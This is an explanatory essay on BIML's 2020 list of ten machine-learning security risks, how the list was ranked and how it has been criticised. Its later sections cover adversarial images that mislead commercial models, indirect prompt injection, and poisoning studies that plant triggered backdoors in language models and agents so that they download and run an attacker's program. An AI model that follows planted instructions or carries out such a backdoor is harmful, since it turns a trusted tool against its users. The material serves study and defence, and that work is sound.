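# BIML's top ten machine learning security risks (2020)

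## What is the BIML top ten, and how were the risks chosen and ordered?

The BIML top ten is a ranked list of security risks in machine learning. Four researchers at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, published it in January 2020. Machine learning (ML) software learns its behaviour from data. A spam filter, for example, derives its rules for recognising spam from messages that people have already sorted. An ML system is the software together with the data, processes and outputs around it. The list covers both deliberate attacks and engineering mistakes. An attacker who can reach the data can change what the software does without touching its code, and engineers who prepare the data badly can do the same by accident.

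The authors are Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett. McGraw is the best known, for his work in software security, the practice of building programs to resist attack instead of repairing them after a break-in. He joined the security firm Cigital as a research scientist in 1995, became its chief technology officer, and was a vice president at Synopsys from 2016 to 2019, according to his CV (McGraw, 2026). He had started in artificial intelligence, and *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) covers his doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his first publication, in 1989, on a neural network. When he retired, he returned to the ML literature to see what had changed in thirty years, and concluded that the people writing it knew next to nothing about security. The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning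 security* recounts how he and three associates founded BIML in January 2019.

A year later, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) published the group's first large piece of work, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. They identified 78 risks and placed the ten they considered most important near the front. The cover of Version 1.0 is dated 13 January 2020, but BIML gives the publication date as 20 January. In June, a five-page article in the IEEE's magazine *Computer*, *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020), presented the ten separately.

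### A design review of a generic system

An architectural risk analysis (ARA), sometimes called threat modelling, is a component-by-component review of a system's design, done before or while engineers build the system, to find what could go wrong. It differs from hunting for bugs, which are mistakes in code. A design flaw is a mistake in how a system is put together, and it can do harm even when every line of code is correct.

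One of the lesser risks in BIML's report is data exposure that comes from the choice of algorithm rather than from a bug that could be patched. Some learning methods, such as k-nearest neighbours, classify a new case by comparing it with stored examples. A hospital that uses such a method on medical records has to keep some of those records on the servers that answer queries.

McGraw and his co-authors took this approach because ML security reminded them of software security in the 1990s, when hackers kept exposing bugs, vendors patched them one at a time, and few people asked why the software was so poor. They thought attacks on ML were getting the same excited coverage, while the underlying design was again being neglected.

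An ARA needs a design to review, but ML systems vary a good deal, so BIML drew a generic system with nine components. It reasoned that a risk to the generic system will almost certainly apply to a specific one. BIML illustrates the components with Google's Neural Machine Translation model, which was used in Google Translate.

The process starts with *raw data in the world*, in this case Google's internal datasets, whose sources include Wikipedia articles and news sites. During *dataset assembly*, the raw text becomes pairs of matching sentences in two languages, and a separate model splits the words into smaller pieces. The *datasets* are a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set for checking it afterwards. The generic design adds a validation set, which engineers use to adjust settings along the way. The *learning algorithm* consists of an encoder network that reads the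 source sentence, a decoder network that writes the translation, and an attention module that links them. *Evaluation* determines when training can stop. Google's engineers trained the model until its test set scores were consistent under BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality.

After that the system goes into service. *Inputs* are sentences in the source language. The *model* consists of millions of numbers learned in training and the settings the engineers chose. The *inference algorithm* runs the model on each input, and the public uses it as Google Translate. *Outputs* are sentences in the target language.

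The authors ranked the risks they found in each of these components. Every risk has a label giving its component, its rank there and a short name, so "raw:1:data confidentiality" is the first-ranked risk to raw data. Raw data has 13 risks, the learning algorithm 11 and dataset assembly 8. Datasets, evaluation and outputs have 7 each; inputs, the model and inference have 5 each. Another ten, including malicious insiders and denial of service, apply to the system as a whole. These counts come from McGraw's (2021) lecture slides, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, and add up to 78. The report has 79 labels because it uses the number 3 twice among its inference risks.

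### The ten risks

The table lists the ten risks in BIML's order. The last column gives the component risks that BIML cites under each heading.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial examples | An attacker alters an input, often very slightly, so that the system gives a wrong answer | input:1 |
| 2 | Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data from which the system learns | data:1 |
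| 3 | Online system manipulation | An attacker gradually retrains a system that keeps learning while in use | alg:1, inference:1, data:7 |
| 4 | Transfer learning attack | A compromised or unsuitable base model passes its faults to the systems that others build on it | data:2, model:1, model:2 |
| 5 | Data confidentiality | Sensitive training data becomes part of the model, and an attacker extracts it | raw:1 |
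| 6 | Data trustworthiness | Data sources or sensors are unreliable, unsuitable or open to tampering | raw:2 |
| 7 | Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat a result, and nobody notices | alg:2 |
| 8 | Overfitting | The model memorises its training data and fails on new data | eval:1 |
| 9 | Encoding integrity | The way engineers filter and represent the data biases the model | assembly:1, raw:5, raw:10 |
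| 10 | Output integrity | An attacker changes the output on its way from the system to the world | output:1 |

McGraw and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks from intrinsic design flaws, which well-meaning engineers introduce by mistake. They call both kinds of risk equally valid but do not sort the ten by kind. Some are easy to classify, such as data poisoning, which is deliberate, and overfitting, which can result from careless work alone. The risk from a base model could be either kind, because the model may be sabotaged or just unsuited to the task. Attackers can also exploit flaws that engineers left by accident.

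BIML speaks of risks because some security problems do not need an attacker, and it keeps the word "attack" for the deliberate exploitation of one or more risks. For the same reason, McGraw (2023), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a later version of the lecture, objects to calling the field "adversarial machine learning", a name that implies an attacker.

### How BIML chose the ten

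BIML explains its method of selection only briefly. After working through the components, its researchers considered the system as a whole and picked the ten risks that they "believe" matter most. They do not score each risk's likelihood or potential damage, and they describe no procedure for comparing risks in different components. The list rests on the judgement of four people who had spent a year reading the research literature.

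The labels show that the first-ranked risk of each of the nine components appears in the top ten, though the authors never state this as a rule. These nine risks fill eight places, because the first-ranked risks of the learning algorithm and of inference both concern systems that keep learning in use and share third place. The other two places, data trustworthiness and reproducibility, hold the second-ranked risks of raw data and the learning algorithm. The second-ranked risks of datasets and of the model are also included, under transfer learning.

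If BIML did choose the risks this way, the ten are more a survey of the generic system's components than a list of its ten worst problems. A component's leading risk would be included however mild it was, while a component with several grave risks would be underrepresented. Some omissions fit that reading. Copying a model by observing its inputs and outputs is one of the six types of attack in BIML's taxonomy, yet it ranks fifth among the model risks and is absent from the ten. The system-wide risks are all absent too, which is odd for a selection made with the whole system in mind. Alternatively, BIML may have chosen the ten first and numbered the component lists to match.

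Data risks are over-represented in the top ten. Five of the ten (poisoning, transfer learning, confidentiality, trustworthiness and encoding) have their first label in one of the three data components, which are raw data, dataset assembly and datasets. Those components hold 28 of the 78 risks, so a proportional share would be three or four places.

### Why adversarial examples come first

McGraw and colleagues deliberately emphasize data. They "go out on a limb" to say that data are the most important thing to consider in securing an ML system, and that the learning algorithm presents far less risk. Later in 2020, in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw estimated that the datasets engineers use to train, test and operate an ML system account for 60% or more of its security risk, and that the algorithms, source code and other technical parts account for the rest.

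McGraw gives no calculation for the figure, and it cannot come from counting the 78 risks, because the three data components contain about 36% of them, or 42% with inputs added. It is better read as a claim about where engineers should focus, and McGraw uses it that way. He argues that if most of the risk lies in data, engineers should start by reviewing the whole design rather than the code.

BIML ranks adversarial examples first, though one would expect people who hold this view to put data poisoning at the top. BIML is openly ambivalent about adversarial examples, writing that coverage of them "might be disproportionately large, swamping out other important ML risks". A list intended to restore the balance could well have ranked them lower.

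Two remarks elsewhere in the report partly explain the order. BIML writes that malicious input is among the most important categories of risk in computer security generally, and that adversarial examples are the ML version of it. BIML also uses "raw data" broadly, to include the inputs to a working system as well as the training material, so an adversarial example counts as bad data. On this reading, the first six risks all concern data, if transfer learning is filed under datasets as BIML does, and the order looks less at odds with the principle. BIML does not make this argument itself.

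McGraw's later talks and interviews add little about how the risks were ordered. The *Expert Insights* article and the slides from 2021 and 2023 repeat the first five in the same order without explanation. In an interview with IEEE, he says only that the group identified the 78 risks and then the top ten. Dark Reading's 2020 news report, *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, describes adversarial examples as the biggest and most commonly discussed risk, which restates the ranking. These sources give no grounds for treating the fourth risk as measurably worse than the sixth.

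BIML has since argued that security does not lend itself to that kind of measurement. The newsletter announcing BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) includes the criticism that AI benchmarks capture narrow performance, and Schneier's *On AI Security* (2026) reproduces a passage from the group's work concluding that "we still don't get a security meter for AI". This is a fair reason for leaving out numerical scores but a weaker one for leaving out the grounds of the ranking, because the second part of the 2020 report advises engineers to deal with one or two major problems first and then move on in order of severity. Engineers can only do that after analysing their own system. The report offers its risks as a starting point for such an analysis, and that is the safest way to use the top ten.

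### McGraw's own case against top ten lists

McGraw had criticised lists of this type long before he helped to write one. In 2009, he responded to a new list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors with an InformIT column, *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don’t Work*. He acknowledged that such lists get software people thinking about attackers and attract useful press attention. Several of his eleven reasons are directly relevant to BIML's top ten.

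One of McGraw's complaints about top ten lists was that they concentrate on bugs, when roughly half of all software defects are design flaws. That complaint does not apply to BIML's 2020 list, which came out of a design review. The list also had a respectable model in the IEEE Center for Secure Design's top ten design flaws, which McGraw, Bonett and colleagues cite in an earlier paper on the group's plans, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019).

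Other objections from the column do apply. McGraw wrote that a generic list will seldom match a particular organisation's real list. BIML concedes this when it says that each ML design deserves its own analysis, and the third risk matters little to a company that trains its model once and then freezes it. The column also faults top ten lists for mixing levels. BIML's ten include an attack technique (adversarial examples), a property to protect (data confidentiality), a statistical condition of a model (overfitting) and a consequence of sloppy science (reproducibility). Lists also go out of date, and by January 2024 BIML had drawn up a separate ten for large language models. The last of the column's eleven reasons was that ten is not enough. BIML's ten headings refer to 16 labelled risks, and more than sixty others appear only in the body of the report.

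McGraw seems to have changed his mind about the value of listing what can go wrong. In 2009 he held that developers gain more from learning to build things properly than from a catalogue of errors. In 2020 he told Dark Reading's reporter that "identifying the risks is more than half the battle", since a designer who knows the risks can work around them. The full report partly supports both views, because it also suggests controls after most groups of risks and gives ten principles of secure design in its second part. The top ten includes neither the controls nor the principles when it circulates by itself.

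Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the report within weeks of its release. In *Threat Model Thursday*, Shostack (2020) called it an important step towards systematic analysis of ML security but found the long list hard to work with. Some of the risks overlap. He could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since insecure storage is one way data stops being confidential. The risks also differ in kind. Some are things an attacker might do, others are things that might go wrong, and "legal" is a consequence of something having gone wrong. He also found several names odd. Tampering with input data appears as "trustworthiness", and "encoding integrity" seemed to him to concern the selection of data. Both names are in the top ten, at sixth and ninth place, so this complaint applies to the short list too.

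Shostack thought these were usability problems, which BIML could test by watching engineers use the document, and he did not consider them fatal. He also asked BIML to connect the 78 risks to the lists of ten. A note at the end of the review withdraws part of that criticism, because the top ten do come from the 78 and are tagged that way in the text. He had also counted the ten system-wide risks as a separate list, but McGraw's slides include them in the 78.

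Shostack's question about how people would use the list is harder to dismiss. Threat modellers often work with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that a team can run through in a meeting. Shostack thought the long list, which he named the BIML-78, was more like a library, and he asked when, and in what kind of session, anyone was supposed to consult it. McGraw has since said on his website that the 2020 work was used in the threat modelling tool Irius Risk, by Google for internal analysis, and by the United States Air Force in its calls for research proposals. He does not say whether any of them relied on the ranking.

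## How do the first five risks work, and how serious have they proved?

### Adversarial examples

McGraw and colleagues mention adversarial examples, or altered inputs, such as a stop sign that a classifier reads as a speed limit sign and a spam email that passes for ordinary mail. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. This seems odd at first, because a small change to the input should have a small effect on the answer.

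A linear model shows how small changes to many inputs can add up to a different answer. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1.0, enough to flip the answer if the score was less than 1.0 below the dividing line. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03, so a model can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail under this attack. Neural networks are not linear, but they often respond to small changes almost as if they were. The attacker works out which way to push each input from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to changes in each input.

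In 2022 there was little sign that criminals went to this trouble. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. In those 100, the phishers seemed to have used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping logos and restyling or leaving out company names.

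The researchers admit that nobody can prove how an attacker made a given page. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss an adversarial example that made the detector confidently wrong. Still, they argue persuasively that attackers have no economic reason to compute gradients while a blurred logo works. The classifier may not be the main obstacle either. At Facebook, spammers first had to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and abnormal behaviour, and a blocked spammer could not tell which check was responsible.

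The stakes have risen since then, because people now ask models to judge images for them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used public image models to alter images, then showed them to commercial systems whose workings they could not see, a technique that dates from 2016. In most tests they changed each colour value by no more than 8 on a scale of 255. They altered eight photographs of famous events, including the Moon landing, so that a model would associate them with the words "fake news". Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so every time. When the researchers made larger changes, five of the models they tried described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe to take in pregnancy.

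The team chose its images by hand, and pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise. It was also harder to make a model give a specific wrong answer than to make it miss the right one. When the team tried to make four models mistake one celebrity for another, the models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22% to 54%. These were researchers' demonstrations, so they show that the attack takes few resources and works on real products, but not how often anyone uses it.

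Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and generate more, are open to a cruder kind of malicious input. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants written instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because applications feed trusted instructions and outside text to the model in a single stream, with no reliable boundary between them. It fits BIML's broad idea of malicious input, but its mechanism is closer to "API encoding", a system-wide risk outside the top ten, under which the report warns against mixing data with commands.

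Planted prompts already appear on the live web, but rarely. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Their keyword search will have missed unusual wordings. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections, and many were attempts to detect AI crawlers or keep them away from content. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at 8%. Compliance fell to about 1% or less when the page's structure was left in.

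Determined attackers succeed more often than that suggests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without leaving any clue in the final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers seldom can, and the organisers treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But even a 0.5% success rate is worrying for a system that reads thousands of emails, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

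### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data used to train a model. BIML gives the example of someone publishing false figures to influence a model that forecasts financial markets. It advises engineers to work out what share of the training data an attacker could control, and how fully.

The first half of that advice makes sense when the attacker wants to shift a model's general behaviour. If 1% of the numbers in an average are too high by 10, the average is too high by 0.1, and adding more correct numbers dilutes the error. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) similarly reports that a language model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

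In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker wants the model to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the fraction of poisoned training data matters for this kind of attack. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). In the main comparison, they increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained some ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model write gibberish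 whenever the phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. These made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction needed fell more than twentyfold while the number stayed the same. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made no real difference. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the result.

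An engineer who followed BIML's advice literally would have wrongly judged the largest of these models the safest. One likely reason is that a rare trigger hardly occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does not contradict what the model learns from the poisoned text. The researchers add that larger models learn more from each example.

The result has limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether its backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic said in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, since someone who can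 place one page can always make it longer.

More harmful behaviour seems to require more poisoned training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent (a model that runs commands on its user's computer) download and run an attacker's program. They planted 2,500 poisoned documents in the training text of a model with 4 billion parameters, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. After all its training, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of the test prompts. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, it did so on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so both are rough.

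*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds that comments posted on public websites would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages carried comments. Roughly 72% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. The team only simulated the posting, so the estimate doesn't account for comments that moderators would have deleted.

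Engineers should therefore ask how many documents an outsider could add to the training data, as well as BIML's question of what share those documents would make up. If they train on the open web, an outsider could probably add enough to poison the model.

### Online system manipulation

Most ML systems stop learning after training, but an online system keeps learning from the inputs it receives in use. BIML warns that an attacker can exploit this to "retrain" the system gradually. The familiar example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it began posting racist and sexist messages. The example is imperfect because some of Tay's worst messages only repeated what users had told it to say. BIML mentions Tay when discussing the public's perception of ML, not online learning.

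A fraud detector might keep a running estimate of a customer's normal payment and move it 1% of the way towards each new payment. Suppose the estimate starts at £100 and a thief with access to the account makes payments of £200. The first payment moves the estimate to £101 and the second to £101.99. After n payments, the gap between the estimate and £200 is 0.99ⁿ of its original size, so it halves after 69 payments, when the estimate reaches £150. No single step was larger than £1, so an alarm that looks for sudden jumps in the estimate would not have gone off.

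Honest traffic slows this down. If only one payment in ten is hostile, the estimate settles near £110, however long the attack lasts. In a system of this type, the attacker's share of recent input is what matters, so BIML is right to ask about fractions.

BIML suggests periodically resetting the system to a known state. In the example, a reset after every 20 payments would limit the drift to about 18% of the gap. A reset also erases whatever the system had properly learned, and it is useless if the saved state dates from after the attack began.

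The risk does not strictly apply to a chatbot whose parameters are frozen. But many chatbots now keep notes about their users or look things up in stored documents, and a hostile entry there can influence later sessions without changing the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers poisoned an agent's long-term memory. Defending against this is easier than defending a true online system, because an operator can read a memory and delete the bad entry, but nobody can remove a bad lesson from a model's parameters.

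Retraining on user feedback is closer to what BIML had in mind, but it happens in batches. Other researchers whom Hu and colleagues cite have planted backdoors through the preference ratings that developers use to train assistants. Developers can inspect the data between batches. The phishing detector that Apruzzese's team studied worked somewhat like this. It sent uncertain pages to human analysts, whose verdicts helped to improve it, so attackers could choose the pages but not the labels.

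### Transfer learning attack

Most organisations fine-tune someone else's base model for their own purpose instead of training a large model from scratch. BIML describes two ways an attacker could exploit this.

One way is to develop adversarial examples at leisure on the public base model and then try them on the private, fine-tuned version, which is likely to share many of the same weaknesses. The best recent evidence that attacks carry over comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose images worked on commercial systems from several companies after being developed entirely on public models. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside those companies knows how closely their systems resemble the public ones, and the experiment did not compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Attacks would probably carry over more easily between two such models, because they have more in common.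 The same researchers note that images which mislead a model about what they show transfer reliably, while images that carry hidden instructions do not.

The other way is to plant a Trojan, also called a backdoor, in the base model and wait for others to build on it. This works only if the Trojan survives their fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested this by poisoning 0.1% of their models' initial training text, then training the models on clean data in three further stages. This time the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

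Before that clean training, the success rate had been low because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught it the format and so activated the backdoor. A buyer who tested the base model for this behaviour would probably have found little. Ordinary quality tests would not have helped either, because the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on image models that also relies on fine-tuning to activate a backdoor.

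The evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. With the same poisoned text, the attack succeeded after all training 13.1% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Training on clean data left about 40% of the bias in their smallest model and under 15% in one ten times the size. Their models were mostly smaller, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to one specific trigger, which clean data hardly affects.

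BIML asks people who publish models to describe exactly what their models do and how they control the risks. This does not help if a publisher lies or does not have this information. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in monitoring an agent's actions. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually try to run a command, which software can block or send to a person for approval.

### Data confidentiality

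A model trained on private data retains some of that data, so securing the original files does not protect what the model retains.

Attackers can exploit this in two main ways. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, especially when they overfit. The attacker submits the record and checks whether the model's confidence is unusually high. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. This attack requires already having the record, whereas extraction recovers text that the attacker did not have, for instance by giving a language model the start of a passage and letting it continue with memorized text.

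The strongest known protection is differential privacy, which BIML calls promising and describes only in words. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Engineers usually achieve this by limiting each example's influence on the model during training and then adding random noise.

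The protection that differential privacy gives depends on ε, so BIML overstates it in writing that an observer of a differentially private system is "not able to determine" whether it used someone's data. If δ is zero and an attacker begins with even odds that a person is in the training set, then with ε = 0.1 the attacker can never become more than about 52% sure. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 8 it is over 99.9%. A limit that high provides almost no guarantee, although real attacks may fall well short of it. The definition also covers one record at a time, so if the same secret appears in ten records, the effective ε is ten times larger. Smaller values of ε require more noise, which generally makes the model less accurate.

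BIML's other controls are more modest. Engineers can design the system to make extraction difficult, strip identifying details from the data before training, and log queries to spot anyone probing for secrets. The log itself will then contain sensitive data and need protection.

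## How do the last five risks work, and are they security risks?

Several of the last five risks, such as a model doing badly on new data, can arise without an attack and look more like ordinary engineering faults than security problems. McGraw and colleagues count them as security risks because they see security as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to a whole system rather than to any single part, and argue that no system that is "unreliable and fragile" can be secure. In his slides, McGraw adds that insecure systems invite attacks.

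Taken strictly, this answer implies that a system must be reliable to be secure, but not that every reliability fault is a security risk, let alone one of the ten most important. A more useful test is whether a fault would help an attacker by making an attack easier to carry out or harder to notice. BIML also counts harm that no attacker causes, but this test separates the faults that need a security team from those that other engineers can handle.

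### Data trustworthiness

ML systems often depend on data sources that their engineers do not control. BIML asks whether the data are suitable, whether the sensors are reliable, and what happens if an input drifts, changes or disappears. Unlike poisoned data, untrustworthy data can be nobody's fault. They can also reach a model after training, as input.

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from a public weather feed in Celsius, and the supplier switches to Fahrenheit. A simple range check would reject a mild day of 20 degrees, which now arrives as 68. But a cold day of 5 degrees arrives as 41, a plausible heatwave, so the model forecasts demand for air conditioning instead of heating. BIML warns that a public source may recode its data in this way. It recommends automatic checks for mismatched units and outliers, and version control for datasets so engineers can find out what changed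 and when.

Labels can be untrustworthy too. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of security research on LLMs, warns about the widespread use of language models to label data. These labels can look correct but contain subtle errors, which a model trained on them will learn.

BIML's answer to the objection is convincing here because an attacker can cause the same failures that happen by accident. Someone can blind a sensor or delay data on the network, and engineers may at first be unable to tell sabotage from a fault. The same defences work against both. BIML suggests overlapping sensors, preferably of different kinds, since two identical cameras will fail in the same fog or bright light.

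However, this risk is not clearly separate from poisoning. BIML's description of it also includes the question of how an attacker might tamper with raw data, which is why Shostack found the name odd.

### Reproducibility

BIML criticizes ML research reports for leaving out critical details. It also says results can change dramatically when engineers repeat the training on another graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most ML arithmetic. It adds that researchers often tune their own system until it beats an older one, the baseline, without tuning the baseline as carefully.

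Hardware can change results because different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and computers round as they add, so the order can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by comparing the candidates' scores. If two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

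*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many requests the system handles together), using settings that should always produce the same answer. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Cooper's team rewrote the main calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the chip, and those calculations then gave identical results on three generations of GPU. Both studies ran finished models, whereas BIML's remark was about training, where small differences have many more steps in which to grow.

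Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause of differing outputs. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave it different input. This change, rather than the hardware, made up to 37.6% of prompts produce different outputs on different GPUs.

Missing details are still common, even in security research. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on LLMs from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. One was failing to identify the exact version of a model, which matters because versions with the same name can differ in how well they resist attack. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the team found.

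A result can also be wrong because of data leakage, where the way researchers collected or prepared their data created a false connection between the inputs and the answer. The term doesn't refer here to secrets escaping. For instance, a model can easily predict high blood pressure if its inputs include whether the patient takes drugs for it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on the project's page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In computer security, a review of 30 papers had found pitfalls in 22.

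The two researchers treat their published figures as a lower bound. Their survey collected only reviews that had found something wrong, so the figures don't give an error rate for science. They still support BIML's worry that nobody notices such errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

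Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined papers on predicting civil wars that reported a large advantage for complex ML models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage. This was the kind of mistaken conclusion that BIML describes, in which a new method only seems better than a simple one, although unequal tuning was not the cause here.

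Reproducibility matters for security because repeating a process is a way to check for tampering. With ordinary software, an inspector can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the two copies bit by bit. A difference suggests that someone has interfered. An inspector who retrains a model from the recorded data learns much less, because training runs differ even without tampering. If nobody recorded the data and settings, the inspector cannot repeat the training at all.

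This loss is real but indirect. A badly written paper doesn't give attackers a way into a system, and a perfectly reproducible model can still contain a backdoor. Reproducibility is better described as a condition for auditing a system than as one of its ten worst risks. Leakage is more directly dangerous in security products, where a company may rely on a detector that misses most attacks because its test score was inflated.

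### Overfitting

Overfitting is the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. A model that misclassifies 1% of its training examples and 15% of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points. BIML writes that in the extreme case, the model is in effect a lookup table of its training data.

BIML says that overfit models are easy to attack because an adversarial example need only be a short distance from a training example. Apparently, the reasoning is that a model that memorises its training examples may learn little about the space between them, so a small change to one of them can produce a wrong answer. McGraw and his co-authors cite no experiment for this. Overfitting also cannot fully explain why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, since a linear model that adds up 1,000 tiny changes is vulnerable even if it handles ordinary new data well.

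The link with membership inference is much firmer, because a short calculation proves it. Suppose the attacker has a record and its correct label, and guesses that the record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. With the model above, the attacker will say "yes" for 99% of the training records and for 85% of other records. The difference is the attacker's advantage, and it always equals the overfitting gap:

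(1 − training error) − (1 − test error) = test error − training error

If half the records come from the training set, this attacker is right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The attack is weak, but it is about the crudest one possible, and an attacker who also looks at the model's confidence may do better. A large gap therefore guarantees that the model leaks information about membership, but a model with a small gap may leak it too.

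Large neural networks can fit every training example, including some with wrong labels, and still do well on new data. This complicates the classical view that a model that fits its training data perfectly has also fitted the noise and will do badly on anything new. Zero training error therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. As a model grows, its test error can rise until the model is just big enough to fit the data exactly, then fall as it grows further, a pattern researchers call double descent.

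Language models can also memorise particular passages even when they barely overfit on average. Suppose a model trains on ten million documents of similar length and memorises 1,000 of them, or 0.01%, word for word. Even perfect predictions on those documents would reduce the average training error by only about 0.01%. An engineer who looked only at the averages would not notice the problem, even though an attacker might extract 1,000 private documents.

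Engineers can measure the gap only with test data that the model has never seen. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to the fine-tuning data, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Memorising test data raises a model's test score, which makes the model look less overfit.

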